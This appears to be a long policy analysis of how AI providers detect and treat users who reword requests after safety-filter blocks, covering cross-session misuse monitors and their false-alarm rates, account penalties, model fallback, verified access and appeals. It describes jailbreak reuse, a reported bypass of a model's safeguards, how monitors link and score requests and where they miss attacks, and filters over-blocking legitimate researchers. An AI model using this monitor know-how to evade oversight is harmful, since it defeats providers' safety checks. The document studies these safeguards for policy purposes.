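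Explanations therefore worked much better than rewording, but they also raised the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply for every model, from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Every simulated user was honest, so the study doesn't show whether any model would have noticed if someone with a forbidden purpose had sent the same sentence about a marketing course.

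### Whether anyone can check the context

A provider can check a user's explanation against other information it has. If a user says she is testing her employer's server, files in the conversation may show whose server it is, and months of similar work on the account would make her claim more believable. This is evidence that her story is consistent, which is weaker than evidence that it is true.

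Failure to prove an explanation reveals very little about the user. In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a doctoral student with five years of immunology research complained about blocks on routine work. The student used a personal account that the department paid for, so the account would not have shown that the work was academic. Many students and freelancers are in the same position, and only a check outside the conversation, such as verified access, could help them.

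### Repeated tries and the account's record

Ten near-identical requests in a few minutes may come from someone probing the filter, or from someone who needs an answer and keeps getting an error message that says to try again. People also resend prompts that worked, as Deshmukh and colleagues found with story requests.

Retrying in a new conversation is weak evidence of circumvention, since Anthropic recommends it to Claude Code users who can't find the cause of a block. Similar attempts from several accounts are more suspicious. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), six people attacked a monitoring system for two months. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak even when they changed accounts, and the system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions.

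But accounts that send similar text may belong to different people. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of abusive and coercive messages to chatbots, found that 37.4% of flagged messages were exact copies of earlier flagged ones. One jailbreak template accounted for 191 of them, presumably because many people had copied it from the same place. People also send similar harmless requests, for example when a whole class gets the same assignment. *TwinGate* (2026) describes another system for linking requests and requires that it not flag people who share a harmless aim.

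An account's history can help reviewers interpret a single odd request. Years of ordinary use are reassuring, although a new customer has no such history. A long list of blocks is more worrying, but it includes the filter's mistakes, so a biology teacher could build up a worse record in a month than someone who makes one carefully worded request for something dangerous.

### How a system compares requests

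A monitoring system first has to link related requests. Deshmukh and colleagues did this by counting shared sequences of words, which works as long as most of the wording stays the same. Brown and colleagues' system converts each request, with its context, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds the request to the closest group of earlier ones, or starts a new group if none is close enough. This method can link requests that share few words.

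The system then has to determine whether the user still wants the same thing. One way is to have the model draft a hidden answer to each version of the request and compare the two. If the restricted material is missing from the second draft, the user has narrowed the request. If both drafts contain it, the user either made a surface edit or added an explanation that didn't change the answer. Matching drafts don't prove that the user did anything wrong, since the original block may have been a false positive, so a person or another classifier still has to judge the answer against the usage policy.

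Last, Brown and colleagues add up the evidence over time by giving each request a suspicion score and adding the highest few scores in its group. Suppose the system adds the top three and investigates any group that totals more than 1.5. Three different requests that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would total 1.6, so the system would investigate them even though none would have caused concern alone. A language model then reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

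An early version of this system kept ambiguous examples in memory for too long and raised many false alarms. The researchers' changes included removing duplicates, so a request scoring 0.6 counts once however often someone resends it. But the method they describe removes only exact copies, so a user who followed official advice and reworded the request twice would have three entries totaling 1.8.

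Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, add up something else. They argue that a provider should track what a user has obtained, because anyone can dress up a request with an innocent purpose. Experts first list the components that someone would need for a particular kind of harm. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and records a 1 for each component it supplied and a 0 for the rest. The user's total is

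*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ,

where *v*ⱼ is the record of session *j*, and OR gives 1 if any session supplied the component. If one session gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and another gives (0, 1, 0, 0), the user has two components out of four. The system flags the user when the total reaches a set fraction of the list.

Under this method, someone who has rewritten a blocked request five times attracts no suspicion, because they have obtained nothing. This is much fairer to people who follow advice to reword. But because the system ignores failed attempts, it detects a successful circumvention only after the user has the answer. It also depends on experts having listed the right components, and a web developer may collect several parts of a fraud kit during ordinary work.

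### How accurate the monitors are

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 histories, a mix of attacks, failed attacks and real ChatGPT conversations. Precision is the share of flagged histories that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks the detector flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
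| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Adds up components obtained | about 95.5% (calculated from the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Checking across sessions caught many attacks that were invisible within a single session. But precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If half of the 336 histories were attacks, the third detector raised about 6 false alarms in 168 harmless histories, or 3.6%. At that rate, among 1,000 users with one attacker, it would flag about 36 innocent people and have a three-in-four chance of catching the attacker. Only about 2% of the flagged users would be attackers. The real figure might be higher, because everyday conversations are easier to tell from successful attacks than failed attacks are.

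Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid F1 for this reason. They instead measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. They tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 when a user had divided a harmful task into steps.

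The monitors were much worse at timing their warnings. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as well timed only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the harmful goal was completed. Every monitor did badly by that measure on divided tasks. A warning that comes too early may interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong, while a late one comes after the user has what he wanted.

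Brown and colleagues hid attacks among harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their system caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks and refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, it caught 65.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, while a monitor that looked at one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same rate. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, that false-alarm rate means about 400 interrupted harmless conversations. Real traffic probably contains an even smaller share of attacks.

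The best recent figure comes from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). Its small classifier reads the internal states of a model made by the company Reflection AI and updates its score with every word or part of a word, using what came earlier in the conversation. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages in cybersecurity work, against 72.7% for a language model that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. The researchers labelled each passage separately so that the classifier could learn to tell a harmful request from the refusal that followed it. But they left passages unlabelled when the labelling process gave conflicting results, and did not score the classifier on them. Those passages probably include many of the dual-use requests that are hardest to judge.

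False alarms also accumulate for people who use a model heavily. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk for a whole sequence as

P(*s*ₜ < *λ* for at least one step *t*, given that the sequence is safe),

where *s*ₜ is the safety score at step *t* and *λ* is the threshold for an alarm. If each of 50 harmless requests had an independent 1% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. *Let Them Steal* (2026) makes the same point about a system for catching people who copy a medical model by questioning it. In 500 simulated harmless sessions of 50 questions each, one setting triggered falsely in 4.2% of sessions and a stricter threshold in 1.3%.

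### Suspicion after repeated blocks

The invented example of a million requests can show how much a provider learns from repeated blocks. In this example, 40% of the blocked permitted requests and 90% of the blocked forbidden ones are blocked again after each revision.

| Failed revisions | Permitted requests still blocked | Forbidden requests still blocked | Share forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 950 | 8.7% |
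| 1 | 3,996 | 855 | 17.6% |
| 2 | 1,598 | 770 | 32.5% |
| 3 | 639 | 693 | 52.0% |

After *n* failed revisions, the ratio of forbidden to permitted requests is

(950 ÷ 9,990) × (0.9 ÷ 0.4)ⁿ.

Each failure multiplies the ratio of users with forbidden requests to users with permitted ones by 2.25. A user who has failed three times is about six times as likely to want something forbidden as a user who has just been blocked, but nearly half of the users at that stage have permitted requests. If the provider suspended them all, it would suspend 639 people with permitted requests to stop 693 others. The share of users with forbidden requests would pass 95% only after seven failures.

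All of this assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. If the 3,996 permitted requests that fail the first revision can never pass because they lie inside a safety margin, all of them are still blocked after three revisions, along with 693 forbidden ones. The forbidden share is then only 14.8%, lower than after the first revision because some forbidden requests have got through since, so further failures would be slight evidence that a request is permitted.

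The calculation also assumes that everyone keeps trying. If honest users give up sooner than people with forbidden requests, the table understates how likely a remaining user is to have a forbidden request. It overstates that likelihood if people with forbidden requests leave sooner, perhaps for another company's model.

Honest users with unusual work suffer most from any rule that counts blocks. Suppose a provider investigates every account with at least three blocks in 50 requests. Someone whose harmless requests each have a 1% chance of being blocked would face investigation about 1.4% of the time. For a toxicologist with a 20% chance per request, the figure is 99.9%, so the rule would be better at detecting her profession than anyone's intentions.

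If a provider knew her profession, it could compare her with other toxicologists instead of with the average user. Otherwise it should keep the consequences mild. When half of the affected users are innocent, a short delay for an extra check may be reasonable, but a permanent ban would not be.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI has used delays of this kind. In its June 2026 help article, OpenAI explained that an account with many recent risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity could face temporary checks on every request, whatever the subject. The checks applied to the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Once the models were available in ChatGPT, activity in either ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, could affect the other. OpenAI set no fixed end date because new risky-looking activity could extend the checks.

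OpenAI had dropped this explanation by the end of July, but that does not show that it stopped the checks. Several months earlier, it had said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models face stricter rules. According to its guide to safety checks for GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. To avoid losing access because of one customer, a developer can attach a safety identifier, a code for one end user, to each request. OpenAI can then delay that person's answers while it checks them, or block the identifier. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock identifiers, so it could not undo a mistaken block.

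For cybersecurity, OpenAI may suspend a developer's whole organisation if the developer has not supplied user identifiers. If the developer has supplied them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate research.

Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply "enhanced safety filters" to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and may remove the filters after a period with few or no violations. It acknowledges that these features can produce both false positives and false negatives.

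A more sensitive filter will block more of an honest toxicologist's harmless requests, and if those blocks count as violations, she may never go long enough without one for the restriction to end. Anthropic does not explain whether it counts every block or only confirmed violations. OpenAI's account-level checks carried a similar risk, because activity that merely looked risky could extend them.

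An account's history can also help its owner. The Opus version of Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company is trying to block fewer legitimate requests, partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". It doesn't name the signals. If they include a long record of ordinary use, they would help established customers more than new ones.

In serious cases, a provider closes the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The total covers bans of every kind, so it doesn't show how many involved repeated attempts to get past a filter.

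### Whether following the advice should count against a user

Account penalties raise the question of whether the user acted in bad faith, which filters can avoid. In *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, Buell (2011) considers how the law should treat people who change their conduct to escape a penalty while still doing what the law was meant to prevent. He sees faults in three common responses. Officials can tolerate evasion, which is a mistake if much of the harmful activity happens at the edge of the rule. They can keep writing new narrow rules, which is expensive and may not keep up with new forms of evasion. Or they can use a broad standard, which punishes some people who don't deserve it and gives officials too much discretion.

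AI providers have tried versions of the last two, retraining filters as new evasions appear and blocking whole subjects to be safe. Buell prefers a fourth approach, in which the law tries to identify the evasive person by his state of mind. He argues that some legal doctrines of good faith already do this. In an earlier article, *Novel Criminal Fraud*, he describes how courts deciding whether a new commercial practice is fraud often look after the fact for "consciousness of wrongdoing". In *On the Mental State of Consciousness of Wrongdoing*, Buell and Griffin (2012) ask whether such awareness can itself count towards guilt, given that ignorance of the law is rarely an excuse.

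On this approach, a user who rewords a request because the error message said to do so has shown almost nothing about her state of mind. If the message leads 80% of people with permitted requests and 80% of people with forbidden ones to reword them, then rewording does not change the odds that a request is permitted. The provider can learn something only from the result of the new attempt or the way she changed the request.

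OpenAI's rules leave some doubt about whether rewording a blocked request counts as circumvention. Its help article on account warnings lists attempts to bypass safety filters as a reason for a warning, but OpenAI's messages have told blocked users to rephrase. It would be unfair to recommend rephrasing and also treat it as a violation. A provider could remove the doubt by promising that a stated number of revisions after a block will not count against the account.

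Conduct that the advice does not explain is better evidence of circumvention than rewording is. For example, a user might claim to be a nurse in one version and a novelist in the next, or open a new account straight after a warning. Either can be innocent, since a nurse may also write novels and an employee may be switching from a work account to a personal one. But the provider never advised anyone to change their story, so the user has more to explain.

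Clear advice also makes some later excuses less plausible. A user who has read OpenAI's statement that rewording a request does not make it allowed can hardly claim to have thought it did. She may still believe that her request was allowed from the start, and she could persist with either belief.

Buell's approach has two problems when applied to AI. A court can question a defendant and read his letters, but a provider usually has only the messages, in which a fluent liar may seem more sincere than an honest person who is annoyed or writes badly. A user's good faith also doesn't make an answer safe, so, like the double reasonableness test, it is better suited to deciding whether to suspend an account than whether to release an answer.

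### Privacy, shared accounts and notice

To compare requests over weeks, a provider has to store them or something derived from them. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes committed against them, and a monitor that looks for patterns has to process all of it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company investigates a limited number of cases in depth and notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A system that handles context poorly could mistakenly flag a novelist who keeps revising a violent scene.

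Isak and Dressman's method could store less, since it needs only a list of components for each session. That list is still sensitive if it wrongly suggests that someone is preparing a crime. For business customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious cybersecurity requests, which suggests that a provider with less history may have to be stricter about each request.

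Safety identifiers involve a similar compromise. OpenAI advises developers to scramble email addresses or user names before sending them, and Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* gives the same advice about its own optional identifiers. The provider can then link a person's requests, which is the identifier's purpose, without seeing the person's name.

If several people share an account, its record doesn't distinguish between them, so ten researchers with one false positive each look like one person with ten. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that Anthropic bases warnings to developers on violations across their entire API account, and that people in good standing may belong to an organisation it has paused. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends user identifiers partly to stop one user's misuse from disrupting everyone else. But developers choose whether to use them,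 and if a developer doesn't, its customers have no way to protect themselves.

Users also need to know when their history is affecting their answers. Under the checks OpenAI described in June, someone could wait longer for a recipe because she had asked about bacteria the day before. Without an explanation, she would probably start rewording her request. Publishing the exact thresholds would help people stay just below them, but a provider reveals very little by saying that a temporary check is in force, which subject caused it and when it is likely to end. A warning before any penalty would also let an honest user explain her work, and if someone ignored the warning, the provider would have better evidence of bad faith than a count of blocked requests.

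## Fallback models, verified access, appeals and charges

A toxicologist who has read a clear warning still needs an answer to her question. A provider can use a weaker model to answer it, loosen the filter after checking her credentials, review the block, or have software rewrite the answer. It can also charge for blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive for both attackers and legitimate users like her.

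### From Fable 5 to Opus 5

Suppose she uses Anthropic's app to ask Claude Fable 5 how a component of snake venom lowers blood pressure, and the biology filter blocks the request. The app then runs the same request on Opus 5, so she doesn't have to edit or resend it. She sees a notice that the model has switched, and Anthropic labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

Unless she switches back, the app keeps using Opus for the rest of the conversation, even if her next question is about train times.

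Businesses that reach the models through the API have to set up fallback themselves. Otherwise their software receives a refusal as a successful response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. With fallback set up, Anthropic records which model answered, keeps that record for about an hour, and usually sends later turns straight to that model. The record contains a code calculated from the earlier text, not the text itself. Later answers name the model but lack the marker that announced the first switch, so the toxicologist may not know that Opus is still answering unless the business tells her.

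The switch can also happen partway through an answer. If the text appears on screen as the model writes it, Opus continues from what Fable has written. If not, Opus starts the answer over.

Fallback is most useful to people with ordinary questions. In the anonymous test, Opus 4.8 answered all 43 exam questions that Fable's filter blocked. Fallback is riskier for researchers, because the weaker model may do worse on hard problems and a project may mix answers from two models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) therefore recommends that researchers record the exact model used and every fallback.

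When a safety check delayed a request, OpenAI's June 2026 option let the user retry it on the faster GPT-5.6 Luna. If the user waited instead and the request failed the check, she saw only a message that the content could not be shown. OpenAI stressed that Codex would not silently switch models through this control. The option saved time for people who didn't need the strongest model, whereas Anthropic's fallback supplies an answer after a block.

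### When a weaker model is safer

Anthropic designed Fable's cybersecurity filter to block what it calls "Mythos-level capabilities". Falling back to a weaker model suits that aim, because it removes most of the danger when only the stronger model can solve a dangerous problem, such as redesigning a virus's outer shell. If the weaker model can solve the problem too, only that model's own training and filters can prevent harm.

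These cases can be hard to tell apart, as one incident shows. Digit.fyi reports that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic noted that other models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same ones. That suggests the researchers gained little from getting past the filter, but also that sending such a request to Opus 4.8, the fallback for offensive cybersecurity, would have done little to reduce the danger.

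Fallback also changes the incentive to reword. Let *V* be the value of Fable's answer to the user, *W* the value of the Opus answer, *p* the chance that an edited request passes Fable's filter, and *c* the cost of editing. Without fallback, an edit is worthwhile if *pV* > *c*. With fallback, the user already has the Opus answer, so the edit is worthwhile only if

*p*(*V* − *W*) > *c*.

Suppose *V* is 10, *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 2. A student who values the Opus answer at 8 (*W* = 8) would expect to gain 5 from rewording without fallback, but only 1 with it. Because 1 is less than *c*, she has no reason to reword. Someone who wants a virus design that Opus cannot produce has a *W* of 0 and still expects to gain 5. Fallback therefore mainly stops honest users from rewording. The people who continue are more likely to want something forbidden, but they also include professionals who need the stronger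 model.

### Paying for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, which makes trying again more expensive. It charges the usual rate for the text the user sent.

| Reason for the block | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Yes |
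| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms | No |

If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the request and the text already written, whatever the reason for the block. It says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If the block comes before the answer starts, Anthropic charges only in the categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026, and it may change that list.

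If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of passing, an attacker can expect (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* blocked attempts before the first success. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, each blocked request of 2,000 tokens costs two cents. With a 10% chance of passing, the attacker can expect nine blocks, costing 18 cents in total. With a 0.1% chance, the attacker can expect 999 blocks, costing about $20.

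The charge therefore adds most where the filter already works well. It could matter to a company that needs many thousands of answers to train a competing model, but would hardly deter a well-funded group looking for one wording it can reuse.

The charge also depends on a request's length, not on how suspicious it is. If the toxicologist attaches a 100,000-token collection of papers, each block costs her $1 at the same rate. Three blocked attempts would cost her $3, about 17 times what the attacker with the 10% chance pays. If the request then falls back to Opus, she also pays for that answer, although Anthropic gives a credit for the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model.

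Anthropic's low false-positive rate may not reassure her, since it may exclude blocks inside the deliberate safety margin. She may also have followed the company's advice to edit the message and retry. Anthropic could reduce the unfairness by refunding the charges whenever a reviewer finds a request harmless.

The exemption for cybersecurity helps programmers, who see many false positives, but also lets attackers test the cybersecurity filter without charge until an answer begins. Blocked requests still count towards the limit on how many requests a customer can send, which slows automated testing.

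### Verified access for security work

Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. A penetration tester therefore has little to gain from rewording blocked requests and needs a filter with different settings, which Anthropic offers through verified access.

Until October the programme had one level. It now has three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

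| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and development of attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

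Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check, which typically takes under five minutes. Organisations also supply their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

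Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. No level permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data, and the biology filters stay as they are.

The rules are hardest on people who work alone. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty work. Work for clients needs separate approval, so a freelance penetration tester would have to apply for Red Team Access as a firm. Without accreditation, recent credit for finding a published vulnerability or similar proof, the firm needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration.

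Honest applicants may also fail for reasons they can't change. In another October version of the programme page, Anthropic said it considers the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approval for Blue covers a particular person or service, project, model and product. Red requires separate approval. Businesses cannot extend their access to customers. In its terms for enterprise members, OpenAI still forbids unauthorised access and data theft, but allows malware analysis and authorised security testing that does not enable real-world harm.

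### Fewer options for biologists

Biologists have fewer ways to get verified access. In August 2026 Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, but kept biology and chemistry researchers on Opus-class models. It had just enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life-sciences professionals access to its stronger Mythos-class models. In September IntuitionLabs described this programme as invite-only. Anthropic also said some projects in its rare-disease grant scheme could be eligible for exemptions from the biology filters, but applications closed on 2 August.

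OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers. The immunology student with a personal account would probably need an institution's help to get into either company's programme.

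### Raskolnikov's two regimes

A provider can learn something about a user from their decision to apply. Raskolnikov (2009), in *Revealing Choices*, uses a similar idea in a proposal for American taxes. He distinguishes "gamers", who pay only when not paying would cost them more, from people who pay out of duty, habit, guilt or a sense of fairness. Fines and audits deter gamers but can be wasteful or even counterproductive with everyone else. The government can't see people's motives, so he would have taxpayers reveal them by choosing between two regimes each year.

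The deterrence regime would resemble the present system, possibly with much higher fines. The compliance regime would have fairly low penalties, but taxpayers would have to accept conditions. In any dispute, for example, the government's position would count as correct unless the taxpayer disproved it with clear and convincing evidence. That would badly hurt a gamer with a doubtful tax shelter but barely affect someone who never looks for loopholes. Most gamers would therefore choose the deterrence regime despite its higher fines, and the government could direct its toughest enforcement at them.

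The regimes separate the two groups if joining is worth the burden of the conditions for honest people but not for gamers. Verified access works in a similar way. A penetration tester already has certificates and written permission for her work, so an identity check and stored records are little trouble for her, but they would link a criminal's identity to the evidence against him.

Suppose access is worth 10 to each of them, and meeting the conditions is a burden of 2 for her and 50 for him. She applies and he doesn't. But if a forged identity reduces his burden to 5, he applies too, while an honest researcher who lacks the right paperwork and faces a burden of 15 does not. The conditions then select people for their ability to produce documents rather than for their good intentions. In his own proposal, Raskolnikov also discusses uncertainty about whether the conditions would separate honest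 applicants from dishonest ones.

Under Raskolnikov's proposal, every taxpayer would have to choose a regime, but most AI users never need verified access, so a provider learns almost nothing when someone doesn't apply. Raskolnikov also relies on taxpayers to sort themselves, while a provider can refuse applicants. The provider needs that power because an attacker with verified access can get more dangerous help than he could without it.

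Raskolnikov points to an existing tax rule that is closer to verified access. American taxpayers could already avoid certain penalties either by taking a cautious position without comment or by taking a bolder one and disclosing it. Similarly, verified users may do riskier work if they tell the provider what it is. Emily Satterthwaite makes a related argument in "Tax Elections as Screens", discussed in *The potential of choice* (2016), that the options people choose under existing tax law can give administrators useful information.

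### Complaints and appeals

In April 2026 PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code had begun to block security researchers' work that it had allowed a few days earlier. One of the researchers, Tim Becker, argued that real attackers use models they run themselves and that the blocks mostly affect defenders. He may be right about the most careful attackers, who would not want to reveal a new vulnerability to Anthropic. His argument is weaker for people who lack the skill or equipment to run a capable model.

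A filter blocked another security researcher that month over a question about the settings of a common programming tool. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes applying through a link in the error message and getting approval a few days later. Helton found the verification process "wasn't exactly robust". After the approval, the model still produced a kind of malicious software that the approval expressly excluded.

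This is one person's experience of an early version. Anthropic now asks organisations that do offensive work for much more evidence, but individuals applying for Defense Access still mainly provide an ID and a description of their work.

Anthropic has conceded part of the complaint. In a July 2026 help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, it said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. It asked users, before submitting a report or an appeal, to check that they were signed in to the approved organisation and that the approval covered their type of work. In an email about the programme on 2 September, Anthropic (2026) promised that its staff would review the specific block.

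Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Someone who appeals or reapplies may have to wait days for a response that they might get in seconds by rewording the request.

Appeals help attackers less than rewording does. An appellant has to submit details of the task and wait for a reply, whereas someone testing different wordings gets a result each time. But appeals take staff time. If each of the 9,990 people wrongly blocked in the earlier example of a million requests appealed, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each case, the reviews would take more than 830 hours. A provider could review appeals from a small group of verified users, but probably not from everyone.

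### Rewriting the answer

Software can rewrite a blocked answer in seconds or less. Hu, Park and colleagues, researchers at Microsoft and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested this approach in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, published in July 2026. They let a model answer a request and then had a filter check the answer. If the filter flagged it, a second model wrote a replacement, which the same filter checked once. If the replacement failed too, the system blocked it.

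The main test used 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. Trained annotators wrote them to include many harmful requests, so the rates below would not apply to ordinary traffic. People judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was relevant.

| Set-up | Useful answers shown | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Filter on the request | 47.84% | 1.28% |
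| Filter on the request and the answer | 45.84% | 0.96% |
| Filter on the answer, then block | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Filter on the answer, then rewrite | 95.04% | 2.40% |

Rewriting reduced blocks from 120 requests (9.60%) to 3 (0.24%). Human judges rated all 117 other replacements safe and relevant. The filter had flagged 16 of the 46 harmful answers the model originally wrote, so the other 104 of the 120 blocked answers were false positives by the judges' standard.

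The filter never flagged the other 30 harmful answers, so they reached the user with or without rewriting. Rewriting did not increase the number of harmful answers in this test, but Hu and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to show that the two set-ups are equally safe.

In a separate review of 109 replacements, 72 still declined, while referring to the user's request, and 37 gave a substantive answer. The study counts a refusal as useful if it responds to what the user wanted, so a figure of 95% useful does not mean that 95% of people got the information they asked for. Some replacements on subjects close to self-harm left out details of crisis support. These answers passed the filter, although someone in danger might have been safer with the original.

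The researchers had tuned the rewriting instructions separately for each filter, and the rewriter often replaced words that triggered the filter with more general ones. If this also removes the harmful content, the result resembles OpenAI's safe completions, and the rewriting serves the filter's purpose. If only the words change, the provider has automated the surface edit that it would not want an attacker to make. No one can tell from the filter's score which of the two has happened.

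The human judgements are good evidence that the rewriter did not do this with the 117 replacements. However, they cover short exchanges on four subjects, which do not include biology or cybersecurity. In those fields a harmful answer can consist entirely of ordinary technical language, so a provider that rewrote such answers would need experts to check a sample without seeing the filter's scores.
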